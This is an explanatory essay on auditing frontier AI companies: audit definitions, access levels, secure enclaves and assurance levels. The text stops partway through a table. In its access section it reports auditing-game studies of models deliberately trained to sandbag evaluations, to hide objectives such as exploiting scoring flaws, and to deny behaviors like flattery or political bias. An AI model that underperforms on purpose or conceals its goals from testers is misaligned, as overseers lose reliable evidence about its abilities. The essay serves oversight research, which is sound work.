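# Auditing frontier AI companies: what to audit, when, and what an audit can verify

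## What an audit is and how it checks a claim

In a frontier AI audit, qualified outsiders check whether a frontier AI company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet stated standards. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI at or near the best performance of its time. Financial auditors have long done similar work on company accounts, reading records that the public never sees and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for auditing frontier AI companies. It says that auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although a few early reviews came close. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that test AI models, so some of the people proposing these audits would also conduct them.

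### How developers make and use a frontier model

Most frontier systems have a large language model at their core, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes training in two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of internet text and adjusts the weights until it predicts the text better. The developer then adapts the model, either with examples of the wanted behavior (fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rates the model's outputs and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Developers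 rely on automatic checks far more now than they did in 2023.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. This matters to an auditor because a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. If training continues after the test, the company releases a different model from the one it tested.

Almost all users interact with a model as part of a system, which also includes the company's standing instructions to the model, filters on inputs and outputs, tools the model can operate, and monitoring. Two systems with identical weights can carry very different risks if only one can run code. Companies also have their own staff use models before any outsider gets access, so release to customers comes late in the life of many models, and some are never released. This use by staff is called internal deployment, and Brundage and colleagues count it as deployment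 like any other because a model can do harm from inside the company.

### What companies publish

A developer's safety framework is its published rules for which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, often with thresholds that trigger them. Companies usually publish a system card with each new model (some still use the older name, model card), which describes what the model can do, what tests the company ran and what risks it found. Some companies also publish risk reports, in which they argue at greater length that the danger from their models is acceptably low.

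The company writes all of these documents about itself. It knows more about its models than anyone else, but it also has to decide whether a product is too risky to sell while competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Even a team acting in good faith can miss problems, because close-knit colleagues can share a blind spot. Readers of a system card often cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, or whether the company softened or dropped an unwelcome finding. Some omissions are justified, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would reveal part of the method.

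Suppose a developer releases an invented model, M, with this statement:

> "Before release, we tested whether model M could help with cyberattacks, and it stayed below our danger threshold. Its training used the amount of computing power we reported. Our safety committee approved the release."

It sounds like one assurance. An auditor would have to treat it as several, and would use more than one kind of check.

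### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterizes a model, a system or the organization that runs it. For example, a developer evaluates model M when it gives M a series of hacking exercises and counts how many M completes. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true. An outsider who obtains the logs and recounts the completed exercises is verifying the developer's published score. A careful outside evaluation of M's hacking ability would not verify the developer's claim about its own earlier test, because the developer might never have run that test.

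Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for anything that involves evaluation, verification or both. They define an audit as a formal assessment in which a qualified party systematically checks, against stated criteria, whether claims are true or standards are met. In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), its general guidance for any industry, the international standards body ISO similarly defines an audit as an independent, documented process of gathering evidence and comparing it objectively with the criteria.

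Outside such definitions, people use these terms loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, reports that her team reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts and found "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) used sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for quite different activities. She worries that a law requiring "red teaming" without saying what it should achieve invites companies to treat it as a formality. Researchers also deliberately define the terms differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks on the technology alone and "assurance" for checks on technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues follow accountants in using "assurance" for the degree of confidence that an audit justifies in its conclusion, and they grade it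 in levels.

### Who checks whom

Accountants distinguish three roles. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the practitioner, the responsible party and the users. In an AI audit, these are the auditor, the audited company and the readers of the report. Either the company or the readers may hire the auditor.

An audit's readers affect the work from the start. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators may all read an audit of M, and an insurer pricing the risk of a cyberattack needs different answers from a hospital buying a chatbot. When a company plans to put the report on its website, nobody can list the readers in advance. ICAEW advises auditors to accept the job in that case only if they can identify a typical reader, because otherwise they may be unable to tell which criteria are suitable.

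ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organization being audited. In a first-party audit, an organization audits itself, as when M's developer has its internal audit department examine its testing team. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a stake in the organization and is typically a customer, such as a bank that inspects the developer before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organization or a public authority.

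Sources disagree about how much independence an audit needs. ISO's guidance accepts internal auditors, who should be independent of the activity they audit where practicable. Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit departments can give outsiders credible assurance on their own, however separate they are from the product teams. Bogen treats independence as a scale and notes that more of it can mean less access. An outside firm under contract falls somewhere in the middle, since it may face limits on what it can publish and when. Researchers with no tie to the company can speak freely, but they often lack the technical access to check much, or any way to tell whether the data they received are accurate. Readers can therefore learn little from the words "third-party audit" in a press release unless they also know the terms of access and publication.

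### From claim to conclusion

The committee's approval is the simplest part of the statement about M and shows how an audit runs.

The auditor first makes the claim specific enough to check. For example, "Our safety committee approved the release" might become "The committee named in the company's rules voted, before the release date, to release model M." According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, an auditor can examine a subject only if it is identifiable and can be measured consistently against the criteria, and if it is possible to gather enough evidence about it. Much corporate language doesn't meet these conditions. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm that claim, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

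The auditor then judges the evidence against criteria. For the committee, the company's own safety framework might specify who sits on it and which test results members must see before they vote. Criteria can also come from law, technical standards or accepted industry practice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes legal, ethical and technical baselines and notes that one audit can use all of them. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists yet for frontier AI.

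The choice of criteria also limits what an audit can find. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a particular measure of bias. Bogen thinks this works well for comparing organizations but poorly for discovering forms of discrimination that the measure does not capture. Similarly, if auditors examined AI developers only against their own frameworks, a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

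ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. For the approval, it would include the minutes, the emails, the papers that members received and interviews with the members. A signed statement from management that the vote took place is also evidence, but weaker than an email sent that day. The auditor then chooses a procedure, such as comparing the date of the vote with the release log and asking members separately what they had read. Because time is limited, the auditor usually works from samples on larger questions. Where the procedure involves new tests of a model, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and write down the standard for success before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose one afterward that makes the results look good.

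The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to produce findings, which together support a conclusion. Suppose the minutes show a proper vote two days before release, but emails show that the members received the results of the cyberattack test a day after the vote. The company then meets the first criterion but not the second. The auditor might conclude that the committee approved the release without information that the company's own rules required. The company gets a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and Brundage and colleagues propose putting its objections on the record along with the auditor's reply.

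Last, the auditor states the limits of the conclusion. The report should give the scope, the level of assurance and the reasoning, and list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. It should also name the conditions under which the conclusion holds, such as a particular model version and configuration, because a change to either can make the conclusion misleading within days or weeks. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, and the public gets a summary.

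### The release statement in parts

Broken down the same way, the statement about M contains six propositions that the company asserted or clearly implied. The table adds a seventh, which many readers would infer.

| Proposition | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|
| The cyberattack test took place before release | Test logs, dates and recorded outputs |
| The tested model was the M that customers now use | Checkpoint history; settings of the tested and the released system |
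| The testers were competent and drew out M's full ability | Methods, tools and time allowed; a repeat of some tests by the auditor |
| The result was below the danger threshold | Raw scores, scoring rules and the threshold as written before the test |
| The compute figure is right | Records of training runs and hardware use, set against the reported figure |
| The safety committee approved the release | Minutes, approval emails, interviews |
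| The company has no more dangerous model elsewhere (never stated) | A full list of models, hardware records, interviews across the company |

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The test may have been real and well run, but on a checkpoint from a month before training ended. Or the testers may have used a version of M with all its safeguards in place, so it refused most of the hacking exercises and its low score measured refusals more than ability. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have versions with minimal safeguards for this reason.

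The propositions also differ in kind. An auditor can largely settle from logs whether a test took place, but whether the testers were competent is a judgment on which two good auditors might disagree. The compute figure has no definite meaning until the company says what it counted, for example whether the total includes abandoned training runs and later reinforcement learning. The company also set the danger threshold itself, so M's position below it is reassuring only if the threshold is in a sensible place, which is a question about the criteria rather than about M.

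An audit of M alone would miss the seventh proposition, which is unstated. A frontier developer usually has many models at once, including research models, preview versions for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues observe that a favorable finding about the flagship can be true and still mislead anyone who takes it as a verdict on the company. An auditor can check the stated propositions by examining what the company has pointed to, but checking the unstated one requires establishing that the company has left out nothing important. For that, the auditor has to look beyond M to the company's other models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

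## Why audit the whole company and not only the model

Auditing the whole company requires more access than any company readily gives. Anyone who asks for that access has to justify why someone other than the developer should do the checking, and why the check should cover more than the model the company wants to sell.

### The case for outside checks

Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits in four steps. Outsiders bear much of the risk, including hospitals whose doctors act on a model's wrong answer and firms that criminals attack with a model's help. The company holds the evidence about how large that risk is. It cannot safely publish much of this evidence. It also benefits if whoever reviews the evidence reaches a favorable verdict.

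Brundage and colleagues expect evidence from inside the company to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, so tests of public products would miss them. As systems combine several models to solve hard problems, the final answer reveals less about how the system reached it. A more capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

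The law limits what a company can publish, as do commercial secrecy and the risk of helping attackers. Privacy law restricts access to some training data, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Much of the rest means little without an expert to interpret it. For example, a hospital's purchasing department would learn almost nothing from the raw logs of M's hacking exercises.

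Publishing information is the cheapest alternative to an audit, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to do more of it. But companies can't publish evidence that has to stay confidential, and they still choose what to release.

Self-assessment solves the problem of access, since the company's own staff can see and understand everything, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that even without open pressure, internal auditors may go easy on a model because they don't want colleagues to think they are slowing the work down. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

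Government testing removes most of the conflict of interest, and agencies are used to handling secrets. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But an agency also needs deep access and specialists who can keep up with the technology, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them. This is the weakest part of their case, because more money could fix a staff shortage but not a developer's interest in its own results. Brundage and colleagues still want governments to supervise private auditors.

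In *The Launch of AVERI*, the post announcing his nonprofit for promoting such audits, Brundage argues that the case for them doesn't depend on believing that AI could be catastrophic. Electricity and the internet also gave rise to industries that deal with their risks. He includes a chart that rates AI as getting far less outside scrutiny than other technologies. The chart is only suggestive, since he had AI systems produce the scores and tells readers not to take the details too seriously.

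### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

The argument so far supports only an outside test of M. The reason to go further is the risk of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is judging a whole company from a part that does not represent it. An auditor can make this error even while being entirely right about the part. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways it can happen.

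In the simplest case, the auditor examines an unrepresentative system. Suppose the auditor reports that the public version of M reliably refuses to help with hacking, but the company has also sent a less restricted variant to a data center that a large customer controls. Brundage and colleagues call the failure to see such variants "portfolio blindness."

The configuration can also change after the test. Suppose the auditor tests M on Monday with strict filters and no tools. On Thursday the company loosens a filter because customers have complained about needless refusals, and it lets paying users have M run code. The weights are the same, so the company can truthfully say that the auditor tested this model. Changes to memory, usage limits and the rules for routing requests between models matter in the same way, and a company may make them only for some users or at certain times of day. An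 auditor therefore has to keep comparing the tested setup with the one customers have.

An auditor who looks only at the model can miss dangers that arise when safe parts are combined. A criminal who wants an intrusion tool might ask M for it in five harmless-looking pieces, each in a separate chat, and M would have little reason to refuse any of them. Someone could also build a program that calls M repeatedly, feeding each result into the next step, and get much further than a single conversation would allow. Looking only at the model could also lead the auditor to judge the company too harshly, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little danger behind strong filters and monitoring.

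In the last case, the product is secure but the weights are poorly guarded. M's public interface may have sound login checks and careful monitoring for abuse, while the weights sit on an internal server that too many employees can reach. A thief who copied them could run M without any of its filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and there are probably other cases that are not public.

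Brundage and colleagues argue that these errors are predictable and not rare. Too few frontier audits exist to count the errors, so the claim is based on how the companies work. It is fairly well supported for the first two errors, since developers openly offer many variants of their models and change them often.

### From the errors to three areas of audit

Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to avoid all four errors by combining evidence from models and systems, computing hardware, and governance.

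Auditing models and systems addresses changed configurations and unsafe combinations, because the auditor examines the filters, tools and monitoring along with the weights. It addresses unrepresentative systems only if the auditor knows which systems exist. The company supplies the list of systems, so the auditor needs some way to check that it is complete.

Training or running a large model takes many specialized chips, so records of how the company used its chips are a second source on what it built. If those records show a large cluster at work for six weeks and no model on the company's list accounts for it, the company has either lost track of its own activities or is hiding something, and the auditor would want to know which. The hardware also holds the models' weights, so access to it matters for security too. Accounting for chip use is hard, and Brundage and colleagues accept that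 in less intensive audits the auditor will probably take the company's compute figures on trust.

Governance covers who makes decisions and who is responsible for what, how the company responds to incidents, and whether its culture encourages caution. Weaknesses in these areas are audit findings in themselves, such as the lack of a policy on internal deployment or a habit of cutting corners that interviews reveal. Governance also affects how much the auditor should trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a report on M's hacking tests deserves less weight if its author stood to lose a bonus over a late release.

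Even when the company is the unit being audited, a single audit can cover just one part of it, such as the security of the model weights, as long as its conclusion makes clear how that part relates to the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues want the audits together to cover all three areas.

Even an audit of the whole company would not cover every harm. Their scheme covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, and it covered every entry that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The list therefore fits reported harms well, but the check is weaker evidence that it covers harms that have not happened yet. They leave out slow changes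 across society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Mökander and colleagues likewise think that political reform is a better answer to job losses than auditing.

### Other ways to divide the work

Mökander and colleagues divide audits into three kinds by stage of the supply chain, from the developer to the products that other firms build on its model. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, incentives and allocation of responsibility, and leaves a dated record of how the developer built the model. A model audit assesses what the model can do before anyone adapts it to a particular use. It covers at least performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract personal data from the model. An application audit assesses whether a finished product is lawful and how it affects people, and continues after launch.

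The findings of each audit inform the others. If the model audit found that M gives unreliable answers about drug doses, the application audit of a hospital chatbot built on M would check whether the chatbot's makers had allowed for that. Records of the chatbot's mistakes would then go back to M's developer, and the governance audit would check that the developer has a process for using them. Under the scheme, governance auditors would have the deepest access, including to facilities, documents and staff, while application auditors often need only the product and public information.

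Mökander and colleagues reject the objection that auditors should look only at applications because harm depends so much on context. They reply that some problems, such as those in the training data, are easier to manage at the source. Context does matter for a harm like discrimination, which differs between jurisdictions and is hard to judge from the model alone. Their scheme is strongest on such harms, whereas Brundage and colleagues expressly exclude companies that only build on other firms' models. Mökander's model audit, however, has no separate item for dangerous abilities such as hacking, although items can be added. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extend the scheme to systems that produce images and audio, and acknowledge that its layers overlap, since training data falls under both governance and model audits.

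Apollo Research starts from an AI system's effects on the world and works back through their causes. A system can do damage only if it has some dangerous ability and an opportunity to use it. The ability comes from training, and people in institutions decide how to train the system and whom to give it to. Apollo Research distinguishes five kinds of audit along this chain:

- *System evaluations* test what the system can do and what it tends to do.
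- *Training design audits* examine the data, the compute and the plan for training.
- *Deployment audits* assess the risk of giving certain people or tools to the system, or the system to them.
- *Security audits* look for ways in which the system could gain such opportunities by accident or theft.
- *Governance audits* cover the developer and also the regulators and auditors around it.

The second kind is the most distinctive because an auditor could object to a training plan before the dangerous model exists. By the time anyone can test M for hacking ability, M could already be stolen.

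| Source | Parts | What it brings out best | What it covers least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Models and systems; computing hardware; governance | Models and uses that the company has not declared | Products that other firms build on the model |
| Mökander and colleagues | Governance; model; application | Harm in a particular setting, such as a hospital | Hardware records and undeclared models |
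| Apollo Research | System evaluations; training design; deployment; security; governance | Danger in a training plan before the model exists | Hardware records as a check on what the company declares |

The division into three areas is the most useful one for the release statement about M. The statement includes a compute figure and leaves readers to assume that the company has nothing more dangerous elsewhere. Hardware records are relevant to both the figure and the assumption. A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more from an application audit.

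### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, takes a more limited position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work, where appropriate, and not a replacement for it. It can serve three purposes. Assessors may confirm the developer's own work, for instance by repeating the hacking tests if M scored just below the danger threshold. They may test M with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. Or they may contribute expertise that the developer lacks, which has less to do with checking claims.

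The Forum is cautious because few organizations can do this work well, repeating tests takes time and computing power, and assessors may need information that the developer cannot safely share. Its document leaves "broader AI auditing practices" out of scope, so it does not argue against auditing whole companies.

Both sides agree that outside checks should not replace internal ones, but they disagree about who decides when an outside check is appropriate. The Forum describes developers choosing when to bring in assessors and how deep the work should go, even though developers gain from a favorable result. Its advice also focuses on the model and its safeguards, so a developer could follow all of it and still fall into portfolio blindness. The Forum notes that a reviewer who reads only a company's safety documents learns how the safeguards should work but may not learn how they perform in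 practice.

### Standards, cost and false comfort

Critics can fairly ask what criteria auditors would use, since frontier AI has no accepted ones yet. Brundage and colleagues admit that existing regulation provides few. It mostly requires companies to have some safety policy, and whether that policy must meet particular criteria depends on the jurisdiction. They mention AEF-1, the first standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, but regard it as an early "bronze standard". It covers matters such as the evaluator's access and independence, but does not set how safe a company has to be.

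An auditor can check facts, such as the date of the hacking test, without a safety standard. Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits, which compare a company with fixed rules, from risk audits, which ask open questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. They think compliance audits alone would be inadequate for language models in any case. By checking facts and asking open questions, an auditor can assess much of the statement about M, but can't settle whether the danger threshold is in the right place. Without an accepted standard, an auditor's criticism of the threshold is an expert opinion, and the company can respond with a different expert opinion.

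The second objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. The company also gives up staff time and exposes sensitive information. If audits are voluntary, careful developers take on these burdens while careless ones make similar claims with less money and effort, and the public remains exposed to the careless ones.

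Brundage and colleagues answer that audited companies can recover the cost through easier sales to cautious customers and better terms from insurers. As a partial precedent, aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification mandatory, because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without safety rules. But Brundage and colleagues concede that these market incentives are weaker for a developer with few business customers or no product. Apollo Research expects that if audits are slow and expensive, most developers will not participate meaningfully unless the law requires it. The objection is therefore stronger against voluntary audits than against audits in general.

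The third objection is harder to answer because it implies that a bad audit could be worse than none. Apollo Research, whose own mission is auditing, accepts that audits could do net harm by creating false confidence. A developer might use a favorable report as cover, or its staff might do less safety work because they expect the auditor to catch any problems. Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Releasing only models that pass every test may also select for those that are best at deceiving testers. Where auditors can only make recommendations, the company may publish the favorable parts of the report and carry on as before.

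Apollo Research's remedies are careful communication, better methods, licensed auditors, and regulators who can enforce what auditors recommend. The statement of limits that Brundage and colleagues want in every report would help people who read it, but accountants have long struggled to correct public expectations. Many people still believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. The same misunderstanding would do more damage if the audit covered a whole AI company, because a shallow audit could then mislead people about every model the company has instead of just one.

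## What auditors can see, and how much assurance that gives

How much an audit uncovers depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see, and for how long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to work. Outside testers have often had little of each. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

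### From outputs to internals

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Ordinary users do this too, but a company can give an auditor more, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). If M did badly on a hacking exercise, its chain of thought might show whether it lacked the skill or declined to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system and works regardless of the model's internal design.

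However, the auditor learns only from the answers that happen to come up. If M produces a working attack once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 1,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one, while a criminal can use an automated script to make many more attempts.

Gray-box access also gives auditors some of the numbers a model computes to produce its output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before picking each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. An auditor who receives these probabilities can calculate how likely M is to give a particular answer without waiting for that answer to appear. The company might also share activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it processes text. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers with access to a model's internal state attacked it more effectively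 than testers who could only send it queries.

White-box access lets the auditor see and change M's weights and see everything computed from them. This includes gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output. The auditor can use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat M's safeguards. The auditor can also fine-tune M on a few examples of successful hacking. If M's score jumps, the original test probably understated what M could do.

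People draw these boundaries in different places. Charnock and colleagues classify access to token probabilities as gray-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify access to the raw scores behind those probabilities as "black-box" and include it in their lowest audit level. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor received.

### Documents, logs, training data and staff

An auditor needs access to the company's records and staff to find out whether the company tested a model before releasing it and whether the safety committee approved the release. Even full access to the model's weights wouldn't reveal either.

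Internal documents show what the company planned and believed, and logs show what its systems did. A mismatch between a test plan and a test log is therefore a finding in itself. Staff can explain how decisions are made in practice and point the auditor to records the company didn't think to provide. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders who see a company's internal results and methods may spot blind spots or a danger threshold set at the wrong level. Details such as whether the company tested a specially fine-tuned version of the model can change what a published score means.

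Access to training data lets an auditor check whether the model was trained on the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

How much use auditors can make of all this depends on how long they have. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. A longer period lets auditors design tests for the particular model, fix tests that don't work and rerun tests that give surprising results, but it also takes up company staff's time and can delay a release.

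### Does deeper access find more?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more than black-box access. Charnock and colleagues take the division into black-, gray- and white-box access from that paper, and cite it for the view that limited access makes evaluations less rigorous and their results less trustworthy. Researchers have since tested the idea with auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

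Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This was encouraging, but the game included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

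*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included that test. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability in an evaluation. A "red team" of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

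In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could question the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but it couldn't train the models or use gradients, so its access was close to gray-box. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models, and the only model it declared fit for release turned out to be a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

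Access to training helped more than that score suggests. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, both sandbagging models showed their full ability on it. One of them sandbagged only on hacking exercises, the kind of test in the statement about M, and the blue team ran out of time before it could try the method there. Later analysis suggested it would have worked. However, some models that weren't sandbagging also improved with training, so a jump in the score didn't prove sandbagging. The second phase also gave the team extra hours with models it already knew, so it's hard to say how much of the team's improvement came from access alone.

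The red team made the game hard on purpose by training its models to fool the testers, as a dishonest developer might. The game is still evidence against the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. The results reflect that behavior only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

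AuditBench further complicates the case for deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. An AI agent acting as the auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

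With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best result, 58 percent, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined or altered the target's internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, but lowered the agent's success by almost four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession.

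This is partly because the agent used its tools badly, ignoring some and chasing false leads from others. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to do better. The result therefore doesn't show that white-box access is useless to a skilled human team. The black-box tools that did best needed controls that a normal chat window lacks, such as the ability to have the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. A company could withhold those controls and still truthfully say it gave the auditor black-box access.

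### Protecting secrets on both sides

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's token probabilities can work out details of its size and design, and that an auditor who serves several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A version of M that never refused requests would also be valuable to a criminal.

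The ordinary protections come from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored company laptops, with accounts that expire and give access only to what their role requires. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Companies already share secrets in similar ways during mergers. These measures make leaks less likely and record who saw what, but they prove nothing about the model. When only a few auditors see the evidence, the rest of the team has to trust them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will require simpler procedures and technical tools that work at scale.

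Auditors need to keep their test questions secret from M's developer. If the developer sees the questions, they may end up in its next training run, even by accident, which would make the next score less meaningful. Sending questions through the developer's normal interface reveals them to the developer. The auditor could avoid this by running M on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over M's weights, exposing its most valuable asset.

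A secure enclave is meant to solve both problems. It is a sealed environment inside a computer, and the chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the owner of the data center can't read it. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software does. It signs these fingerprints with a key that depends on secret numbers the manufacturer built into it. The company and the auditor each compare the signed fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run, a check called attestation. The company sends in its weights and the auditor sends in its questions only after this check succeeds. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

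Attestation proves which software ran on a genuine chip. Someone still has to read that software to make sure it doesn't send data out, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is closed-source. If the AI company wants to hide parts of its code, the enclave can restrict those parts to an approved list of mathematical operations that cannot send data out.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between two organizations, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took little more than one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used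 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial tested the procedure but didn't protect any actual secrets.

A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions. Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

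The technical report, written by people from the organizations involved, openly describes the trial's limitations. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single chip. The largest models need many connected machines, and Trask and colleagues list support for such setups as work still to do. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that signed and checked the attestation, so the auditors' protection against Google depended partly on trusting Google. The trial was still a large advance on the one in 2024, but it covered only prompts and responses, and an audit with gray- or white-box access would need much more.

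### Is the audited model the one in use?

An enclave can protect a test of a model without showing that customers use the same model. The company could load one version for the auditor and run another on its public servers.

The easiest check is for the auditor to give both versions the same prompts and statistically compare patterns in the answers. For their second audit level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop "signatures" of this kind. A close match is good evidence that the versions are the same, but not proof, because a small change to a model might affect only answers that the auditor didn't sample.

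Attestation could provide stronger evidence if the public servers used it too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. If an auditor published the fingerprint of the M it tested, customers of such a service could check whether the service's model matches. The check would cover only servers that offer attestation, so a company could still send some requests to other servers.

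A zero-knowledge proof would not rely on special hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a statement is true, for example that an answer came from weights with a certain fingerprint, without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools, including these proofs, probably have to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

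### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine depth of access, time and method. The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Typical conclusion | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
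| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, with filters on or off; some documents; statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | In three weeks of tests, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; undeclared systems; any deliberate concealment |
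| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; undeclared training; sophisticated fraud |
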